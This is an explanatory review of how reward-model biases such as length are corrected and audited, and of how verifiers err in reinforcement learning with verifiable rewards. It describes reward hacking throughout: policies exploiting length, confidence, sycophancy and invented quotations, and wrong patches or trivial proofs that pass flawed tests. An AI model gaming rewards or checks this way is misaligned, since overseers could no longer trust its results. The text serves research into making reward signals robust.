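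In the worked example, the same correction to the same reward model is classified differently depending on how the comparison is set up. With the KL coefficient held fixed, removing the credit for length counts as harmful substitution, because quality fell while confidence rose. With the reward rescaled, it counts as contaminated success, because quality and confidence both rose.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much credit for the marker, or because the marker was part of the quality itself, as when a longer answer contains steps the reader needs. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If removing half the credit works better than no correction, the full version went too far. If no weaker version helps, they infer that the correction removed something informative.

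A drop in quality after a correction does not always show that the marker was worth keeping. In the worked example, length has no value of its own and only tends to occur in better answers, yet every partial correction lowers quality when the KL coefficient stays fixed. A developer should therefore repeat the test with rescaled rewards before concluding that the marker was worth keeping.

### What no audit can tell apart

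In their impossibility theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that nothing a developer could compute from the audit answers alone can reliably separate success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates, the correlation between score and length, and any combination of such figures. The result holds even if the developer knows the exact true reward of every audit answer.

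The proof constructs four cases with identical audits. Each answer has three features, which for convenience can again be length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the reward model's score is

length + confidence + quality

In the audit answers, the three features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The regression finds one unit of credit for length, and the correction removes it, leaving confidence + quality. The four cases are identical up to this point, so their audit figures are too.

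The cases differ only in the starting policy. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, removing one unit of credit for length changes every other feature's average by the negative of that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy's answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
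| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof holds for any small positive number in place of 0.25. Knowing the true reward does not help because the missing information is about the starting policy. A developer can know exactly how good every audit answer is without knowing whether this policy's longer answers tend to be better.

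In the row for harmful substitution, confidence falls. The policy exploits that marker less than before, so "substitution" is an odd name, but the label follows from the rule that any drift counts. Reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence makes confidence rise instead, and the proof works equally well.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also applies only when the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues themselves point out that a developer who audits the starting policy's own answers and knows the KL coefficient can predict the result before training by reweighting those answers. Each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(reward / KL coefficient), and the weighted averages estimate the trained policy's true reward and marker levels.

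The prediction becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the starting policy hardly ever writes. Under the best-of-n formula, moving the output 10 nats from the starting policy would take about 60,000 answers per prompt, far more than anyone is likely to sample for an audit. Reweighting is therefore most useful when training has changed the policy only slightly.

Ranking tests also cannot detect the change of scale that a correction often causes, even when the starting policy is fixed, because halving every score leaves every ranking unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers report the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction, which takes almost no effort.

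### What a sufficient test measures

Lamparth and colleagues pair the impossibility theorem with a sufficiency theorem. If a developer knows the average true reward and the average level of each spurious marker for the policies before and after the correction, they can always assign the correction to the right cell of the outcome table. The proof is short because these quantities define the cells.

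The assumptions matter more. They require that rewards and markers stay within finite bounds, that no marker duplicate another, and that each marker be able to vary while the others stay the same. Markers that count things may not meet this last condition, since a three-word answer has little room for ten exclamation marks. The developer must also have decided which markers are spurious and be able to measure the true reward.

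They advise developers to run best-of-n selection or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families. The panel of markers should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result shows only what they call "no substitution within the measured panel", so a policy that has started inventing supporting details will still pass if the panel doesn't include invented details.

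A replacement marker may be one that the test panel doesn't cover. The paper cites an audit by Zifan Wang and co-workers of the same Skywork reward model it used in its length-penalty experiment. Of 17 candidate attributes, the audit found 10 that the reward model scored higher and a strong language-model judge scored lower. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. A panel that tests for length, confidence and sycophancy would miss both.

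Adding markers to the panel raises the chance of a false alarm. Measured drift is never exactly zero, so developers have to treat small changes as noise. With 20 independent markers and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so a successful removal will often look like a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions. The test also compares only averages, so it would show no drift for a policy that had become more confident on half its answers and equally less confident on the rest.

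### Re-testing a published length correction

Lamparth and colleagues applied this reasoning to post-hoc reward calibration, which Zeyu Huang and co-workers published in 2025. The method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. It can capture nonlinear relationships and needs no retraining.

Fein and colleagues again used the five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model, this time with and without the calibration. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation between score and length, pooled across all prompts, had an average size of 0.316 before calibration and 0.037 afterwards. By that measure, calibration removed nearly all the length bias.

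However, best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The next table gives the average correlation within prompts and the length-controlled win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the calibrated model's pick to the original pick after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | Correlation within prompts, after | Win rate against the original pick |
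|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All four newer reward models ended with a negative correlation. The correlation changed sign in three of them and became stronger in three, but only the two Skywork-Qwen models showed both changes. On GSM8K, all five models ended with a positive correlation, which was larger than before for the four newer ones. The average accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

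Differences between prompts can produce this pattern. Suppose a reward model ignores length among answers to the same prompt but scores essays higher than one-line replies. Long answers will then score higher overall, and the calibration will subtract credit for length. Because the reward model gave no such credit within the essay prompts, the subtraction penalizes longer essays. The reverse may happen on mathematics, because hard problems tend to get long answers and low scores. Fein and colleagues make the general point that corrections tuned to a statistic pooled over prompts need not carry over to best-of-n selection.

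The damage was small, with every win rate within two points of 50%. Two reward models were significantly worse, two were significantly better, and one was unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues also used the same calibration setting for every reward model, as the original work had done, although the calibration's developers had allowed for tuning.

The correlation within prompts does not predict the result either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the most negative correlation and the best win rate. The projection method of Fein and colleagues moved the AllenAI model's correlation from −0.061 to −0.011, close to the ideal of zero, but the model's win rate was 46.2%, the worst in the re-test.

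This failure is also easier to detect than the ones in the theorem. The starting model wrote all the answers, so a developer could have found the changed correlations by grouping the existing audit data by prompt. The re-test is good evidence that a popular audit statistic can mislead, but weaker evidence that audits in general must fail.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to certify a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only in the re-test described above. Another twelve measured policies and reported improvements but did not report drift in a stated panel of untargeted markers. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the true reward changed on a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured a trained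 policy's confidence, the marker that rose under the length penalty.

A missing certificate is not evidence of failure. If the improvements in the twelve works are real, each correction is either a success or a contaminated success, and both shrink the gap between reward and quality. Lamparth and colleagues say that harmful substitution also remains possible, but they define it as requiring a drop in the true reward, so it is possible only where the evaluation missed that drop.

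The survey therefore counts against claims of clean success, but it does little to support the claim that correction only moves the error. The twelve positive results are evidence against that second claim, but the evidence is weak because researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which is an audit distribution built for general use. The theorem shows that such a score can mislead, and several groups have measured how often it does.

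Xueru Wen and co-workers ran the most systematic comparison that Lamparth and colleagues found. They trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of deliberate noise, optimised a policy against each one, and used the other reward models as gold standards. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adding more answers per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. A benchmark with correlations this high is useful for rejecting bad reward models, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different policies.

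Among strong reward models, the relationship between benchmark score and downstream performance can disappear. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight such models in an "on-policy" group. They score from 55.5 to 68.5 on the paper's benchmark, while the policies trained on them with PPO average between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best of these policies. Across the eight models, benchmark score correlates at −0.22 with the PPO result and 0.35 with the best-of-n result. Eight models with such similar outcomes cannot establish a trend, and the results may only mean that each of these reward models was good enough for the task.

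Earlier work found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. In a 2024 comparison by Hamish Ivison and co-workers, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest of four policies. But the four scored within 1.2 points of each other, and each came from a single run.

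Some failures are much larger. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out reasoning before they give a verdict. The two scored similarly on three benchmarks, and when the researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. Yet one policy's performance collapsed across general questions, science, code and instruction-following.

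In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer outputs, while one with 72 billion kept output length much more stable and gave better results under an evaluation that controls for style. The researchers found that RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward-model quality, but a higher score did not reliably produce a better policy. They thought vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

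Benchmarks built around a particular marker may better predict how much a policy uses that marker. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on its hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, produced policies that depended less on style, but it checked only four reward models. The result also fits the experiments on length, where penalties did shorten the answers and problems appeared in features the developers had not targeted.

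Another approach is to weight each ranking error by the harm it should do to the policy's learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) does this because some errors in a reward do no harm in training and a few even help. The weighted accuracy usually predicted trained performance better than ordinary accuracy did across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

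### Whether the test assumes what it is meant to find

The test looks circular because the sufficiency theorem requires the developer to measure the true reward, and a developer who could do that might train on that reward and need no corrector.

Using graded answers to test whether a marker was replaced is less circular than it looks, because the test needs far less information than training does. Training needs a reward for every answer the policy writes, while the test needs only the average difference in accuracy between two policies. If about half the answers are correct, 500 graded answers from each policy give that difference a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 56% to 41%, like the one under the length penalty. Detecting a change of one point, closer to the effects in the calibration re-test, would take around 20,000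 graded answers from each policy, or fewer if both policies answer the same questions. Expert labels are expensive, so substitutions with small effects on accuracy will often go undetected.

The policy also never trains against the test, so it cannot learn the test's flaws. Some optimisation pressure returns when developers try several corrections and keep the one that scores best. But the best-of-n formula puts that pressure at about 1.4 nats at most for ten corrections, which is little compared with a training run.

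Errors in the test still matter if they depend on a marker that has drifted. Overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels when the developer subtracts one policy's average score from the other's. But a judge that favours confident answers will overrate a policy that has become more confident, and may record harmful substitution as success. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise using a judge whose instructions do not share the reward's specification.

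The evidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments varies in strength. For the factual questions in TriviaQA, they had reference answers, and a language model only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched. The AlpacaEval win rates are less secure because they depend on a comparison that was itself corrected for length. Using them as a test repeats the regress, since one corrected proxy is checking another. The researchers acknowledge that these win rates can move when answer length changes, so they do not rely on them alone.

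The other half of the test depends less on the true reward, because a program can count words and bullet points and a developer can ask a policy to state its confidence. But deciding whether a marker is spurious still takes judgement, and the comparisons in the training data cannot settle it. Length is hard to judge because extra words only sometimes carry information.

In some fields even experts disagree about the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate the same answers about mental health. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews traced the consistent differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so a developer could not determine which framework the policy should follow by averaging more ratings.

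## Using language models to find markers and write counterfactual pairs

To remove a marker, or to check that another marker has not replaced it, a developer has to know which features are markers and which are part of quality. The developer cannot learn this from the comparisons in the training data, so some researchers ask a language model to list what matters in an answer, or to rewrite answers so that one feature changes at a time. That language model is another corrector, so the regress argument applies to it too.

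### Why comparisons cannot separate a marker from quality

Suppose a training set contains 500 comparisons, each between a long, informative answer and a short, uninformative one.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 500 | 0 |
| Uninformative | 0 | 500 |

If annotators choose the informative answer 88% of the time, its score must be two points higher under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model can produce this gap by giving two points for informativeness, two points for length, or one point for each. All three fit the data equally well, and their predictions differ only for answers from the empty cells. When a short informative answer is compared with a long uninformative one, the three reward models give the informative answer an 88%, 12% and 50% chance of being chosen, respectively.

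Real data fill all four cells. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. But filling the cells is not enough. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features and two equally large batches of data, which carries over easily to preferences. In the preference version, the percentages show how often each feature points to the answer the annotators chose.

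| What drives the choice | Feature | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Both batches pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Informativeness | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Length | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Length | Informativeness | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Length | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In the pooled data, the two cases produce identical frequencies for every combination of features and choice, including those where the features disagree. Only someone who knows which batch each comparison came from can tell which feature has a stable link to the choice.

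Lin and colleagues prove that for any dataset of this kind, some other process would have produced the same data with a different set of stable features. A learner that sees only inputs and labels therefore has to assume which features are stable, and the assumption can be wrong. They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. EIIL, a method that guesses the batches from the data, reached 67.2% accuracy when the digit's shape was the stable feature but only 17.8% when its colour was. A method that received the true batches reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

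Outside information can replace the batch labels if it meets two conditions. First, it must add nothing to what the stable features already tell us about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be a way to use the information to split the data into groups where that feature's link to the label differs. Lin and colleagues show that their method needs both conditions. A record of which team of annotators made each choice might meet the second condition, but it would fail the first if the teams had different standards of quality.

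### Filling the empty cells with rewritten answers

A counterfactual pair consists of an answer and a version of it that differs in one respect. For example, a developer can ask a language model to shorten a long answer without losing any information, rather than wait for a short informative answer to turn up. The outside information then comes from the language model's ability to tell what counts as information.

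*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which trains a reward model on counterfactual pairs without anyone having to list the spurious markers. For each question, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

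However, improving an attribute can also change markers. A clearer answer may be longer, so the reward model could still learn to credit length. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, because neither answer addresses the question. Training on these pairs pushes the reward model to score both answers equally, which discourages credit for length in general. But a reward model could fit both kinds of training pair by crediting length only in on-topic answers, which is where a policy would exploit it.

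A Gemma-2-9B reward model that compares two answers directly reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. Most of the gain came from questions on safety and reasoning. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Crome beat RRM by only 1.1 points overall and lost to it by 3.1 points on difficult chat questions.

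Srivastava and colleagues also used best-of-n selection, with GPT-4 judging the selected answers. At n = 4, Crome's pick won 28% of the comparisons with an ordinary reward model's pick and lost 14%. At n = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one, so Crome kept its advantage under stronger selection. But n = 32 applies only 2.5 nats of optimization pressure, and GPT-4 may favor some of the same features as the rewriter.

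They also give a theorem in which the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The theorem assumes that rewrites are ideal and that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. The second assumption fails in the example of clarity and length, as they acknowledge when discussing the tie pairs.

### Asking a model what the reward model likes

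Whereas Crome starts from a list of good qualities, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reward model's scores. Its explainer, a language model, reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in score, such as "breaks the solution into steps".

The researchers then test each proposal with the reward model. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. For each pair of answers, the researchers train the explainer to prefer proposals that passed to those that failed.

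For one reward model, this training raised the share of proposals that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, so most still failed at least one. GPT-4o, which had written the explainer's first training examples, produced proposals that passed both tests 36% of the time. The share of explanations that let a reader predict the reward model's preference rose from 74% to 92%.

He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They found six behaviours that seemed to earn undeserved credit:

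- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
- widening the scope of the question
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

To correct these, the researchers had GPT-4o insert them into answers that humans had rejected, then trained the reward model further to prefer the original better answers. They trained a control group of reward models on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

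| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The control group's ordinary data account for 6.0 points of RM-Mistral's 8.5-point gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench they account for only 1.1 of 5.5 points, so most of that gain came from the targeting. The Skywork model, which started highest, barely benefited from either the ordinary data or the targeting. All these scores come from fixed sets of answers, not from trained policies.

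### What the rewriter adds and what the explainer misses

According to the regress argument, a model that rewrites text may leave traces of its own, and a model asked to list biases can list only those it detects.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or disfavour the styles of particular language models, so a language model's rewrite can change a score even if the requested edit has no effect.

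RewardExplainer's two-way test keeps a uniform rewriting trace from producing false markers, but the trace can still make the test miss real ones. Suppose any rewriting raises the score by 0.3. If the behaviour under test earns nothing, adding it and removing it both raise the score by 0.3, and the proposal correctly fails. If the behaviour earns 0.2, adding it raises the score by 0.5, but removing it still raises the score by 0.1, so the test misses a real but weak marker.

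A false discovery requires a rewriter that improves poor answers and worsens good ones. This could easily happen if the rewriter's own style scores between the poor and good answers. He et al. try to reduce this risk by specifying the exact words the rewriter should edit.

The blind spots are harder to deal with. The explainer compares existing answers, so it could not have found the "dhdhdhdh" string before some policy wrote it. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the explainer the newest policy's answers. GPT-5.5 also did the filtering that produced the list of six biases, so any marker it classifies as part of quality would go uncorrected.

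It could also make the opposite mistake. In He and colleagues' illustration of the uncertainty bias, an answer claims "80–90% confidence" with no basis and deserves no credit for the figure. A forecast with a well-founded range does deserve credit, but a reward model may not learn the difference if the range always appears in the worse answer in its examples.

The reward model's scores filter out many proposed markers that have no effect, but the procedure can't reveal markers that the explainer didn't propose.

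### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to measure how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute such as length or sentiment. Their method cancels the effects of a rewriter's unintended changes without having to identify them. These changes distort a direct comparison between an answer and a rewrite that lacks the attribute, because only one of the two has been rewritten.

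Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the attribute, and to ignore the original's score. Let y′ be the rewrite and y″ the rewrite of the rewrite. The estimated effect of the attribute is

- s(x, y″) − s(x, y′), if the original has the attribute
- s(x, y′) − s(x, y″), if the original lacks it

averaged over all the answers. The rewriter has touched both versions, so habits such as correcting typos affect both scores.

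Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and left the others alone. GPT-4o corrected the typos while rewriting, although its instructions were to change nothing else. Two of their reviews received these scores:

| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
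|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 for the initial vowel. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, or −1.0 on average. Comparing each review's two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average, which is close to the true value of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates moved further from it.

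The proof rests on two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is working, and the reward must be a sum of one part that depends on the attribute and another that depends on the unintended changes. If b(ξ) is the part of the reward due to unintended changes ξ, an answer that starts with the attribute gives

s(x, y″) − s(x, y′) = effect of the attribute + b(ξ″) − b(ξ′)

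Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average. They might not cancel for a given answer, so the method can be used to measure averages but cannot be used to verify an individual pair.

Suppose that length has a true effect of 0.5, but the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. Every comparison is then between a long version with headings and a short version without them. If the headings have an effect of 0.3, the estimated effect of length will be 0.8, and adding more answers will not correct it.

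A trace that builds up with each rewrite distorts the estimate less. If each pass adds 0.2 to the score, the estimate is 0.7 for long originals and 0.3 for short ones. The average is still 0.5 in a balanced dataset, but it would be 0.62 if 80% of the originals were long.

Cancellation also fails if the reward model rewards length only in well-written text. Both rewrites are well written, so the estimate applies to polished answers and may be badly wrong for a policy whose answers are poorly written. Some attributes also do not apply to the text being rewritten. For example, when GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

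For several leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite method gave much smaller estimates of length bias than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how it is measured. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases from FsfairX, including length bias. They estimated that the correction had reduced length bias less than it seemed, and may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

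This partly answers the regress. The rewriter has surface markers of its own, as the argument's second premise requires, but they get no credit because they appear on both sides of the comparison. The same applies to training data. Crome's training data ranks improved rewrites above originals and originals above worsened rewrites, so the rewriter's style occurs in both preferred and rejected answers. But in RewardExplainer's debiasing data, every rejected answer is a rewrite and every preferred answer is an original. This recreates the table with the empty cells, and the reward model could learn to penalise traces of GPT-4o instead of the six biases. Rewriting the preferred answers too, without adding the bias, would remove most of that risk.

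### What a guarantee has to assume

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to avoid rewriting. They assume hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and aim to recover the unbiased variables and train the reward model on those alone.

Their first theorem covers a marker that the developer can measure, such as length. It assumes that the hidden variables can be worked out exactly from the text, and that changing the marker noticeably changes the distribution of the variables tied to it. The marker needs to take only two different values. Under these conditions, a model that reproduces the whole generating process recovers all the information in the bias-free variables and none from the others.

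The problem is that Ng and colleagues define "bias-free" variables as those that are statistically independent of the marker. Informative answers tend to be longer, so informativeness is not independent of length, and the method would discard it as spurious. The method is guaranteed to remove the marker, but not to avoid overcorrection where quality and the marker are correlated.

The second theorem uses several annotators instead of a named marker. Each annotator responds to only some of the hidden variables. For example, if one annotator's judgments depend on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables can be recovered if each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the variables and the weights vary enough between annotators. The shared variables are the bias-free ones if every annotator cares about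 every aspect of quality and no spurious feature influences every annotator.

Ng and colleagues call the last two conditions necessary. If all annotators like confident answers, we can't tell from their choices whether they are rewarding confidence or quality. If only some experts recognise an aspect of quality, as with the psychiatrists who worked from incompatible frameworks, the method drops that aspect. Replacing the annotators with language models would make a shared bias more likely if the models learned from similar data. The experiments cover only known markers, so they provide no evidence on how often real annotators meet the conditions of the second theorem.

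### Choosing training data by its effect on the model

Wang and colleagues leave the answers as they are and change how much each comparison counts in training. They first train a reward model in the usual way, on 74,508 comparisons. They then sample many slightly different settings of its internal weights that still fit the data well, and record how the losses (the sizes of the errors) vary together. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss to a training comparison is

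χ = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on that comparison − average training loss)

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled settings. If the settings that do better on a particular comparison also tend to do better on the benchmark, χ is negative, and giving that comparison more weight should reduce the benchmark loss.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, has hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, easy pairs, where it favours the better one, and normal pairs, where the styles match. Wang and colleagues specified a change that would raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, then calculated the smallest reweighting of the training comparisons that should produce it. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the roughly 5% of comparisons that got a negative weight, then retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the reweighted data. A second version set separate targets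 for five types of question.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target for all questions | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets by type | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With one target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. The reward model relied much less on style but did not get better at recognising quality. Separate targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

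These results are weaker evidence than they look, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is fully independent. The outside information again comes from a language model, which produced RM-Bench's plainer answers by rewriting the formatted ones. Any trace it left in those answers would become part of the target.

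The method makes side effects easier to trace. With one target, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training comparisons in which a full answer beat a short refusal. The reweighting had treated these as examples of a preference for length, although the refusals lost because they were unhelpful.

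## Verifiers and the difference between random and learnable errors

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a verifier, giving the policy a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on how long or confident it is, so a verifier could end the regress if it made no mistakes. But verifiers do make mistakes, and the policy trains on them along with the correct verdicts.

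Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. They build on the distinction between random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, while the chance of a systematic error depends on other features of the question or answer, such as the answer's format. A systematic error is exploitable if the verifier accepts a wrong answer because of something the policy can learn to write.

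### What each kind of verifier compares

| Verifier | What it compares | Where its errors usually lie |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The final answer with a reference answer | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | A program's output with the expected output, on chosen inputs | Programs that fail only on other inputs |
| Proof checker | Each step of a formal proof with the rules of logic | Formal statements that differ from the intended problem |
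| Model-based verifier | A response with a reference answer, using a language model | Wrong or empty responses that the model accepts |
| Process reward model | Each reasoning step with patterns from labelled steps | Steps that look valid but are not |

An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. Most of its errors are rejections of correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Checkers can also accept wrong answers, and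 one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

A test suite has the opposite weakness, because a wrong program passes if it works on the chosen inputs. Measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell by up to 29% when it was given 80 times as many tests. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Asking a language model to write better tests did not reliably help. In the same audit, 61.9% of the model-written test repairs were defective and rejected the reference patch, so false rejections replaced false acceptances.

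Proof checkers come closest to a verifier without errors. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, has a small core program called the kernel that checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone had to translate the problem into that statement. Suppose a problem concerns all numbers that meet two conditions, and the translator writes conditions that contradict each other. No number meets both, so the statement is automatically true and a trivial proof passes. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. The defects included statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove.

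A proof checker therefore moves the error from the checking to the specification. The error is less harmful there when people write the statements in advance, because the policy controls only the proof and can't reuse a flaw in one statement on the next problem. The policy has more influence when a program translates the policy's answers into formal statements. In one such pipeline, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

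A model-based verifier can recognise an equivalent answer that a rule would miss, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in another test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

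### How random errors slow or reverse learning

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects. If its errors are random, then

average reward of a correct answer = 1 − FN

average reward of a wrong answer = FP

difference = 1 − FN − FP = J

J is the Youden index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. A negative J means wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

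For each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes anything that all answers receive equally, so only the difference J can steer the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

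Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives some correct and some wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0. If J is 0, the policy drifts. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

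The model-based verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives has a J of 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If half of the policy's answers are correct, J/σ is 1.02, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the signal is about half as strong. If the questions are harder and only 10% of answers are correct, J/σ is 1.03 compared with 3.33, so the signal is less than a third as strong and the verifier slows learning more.

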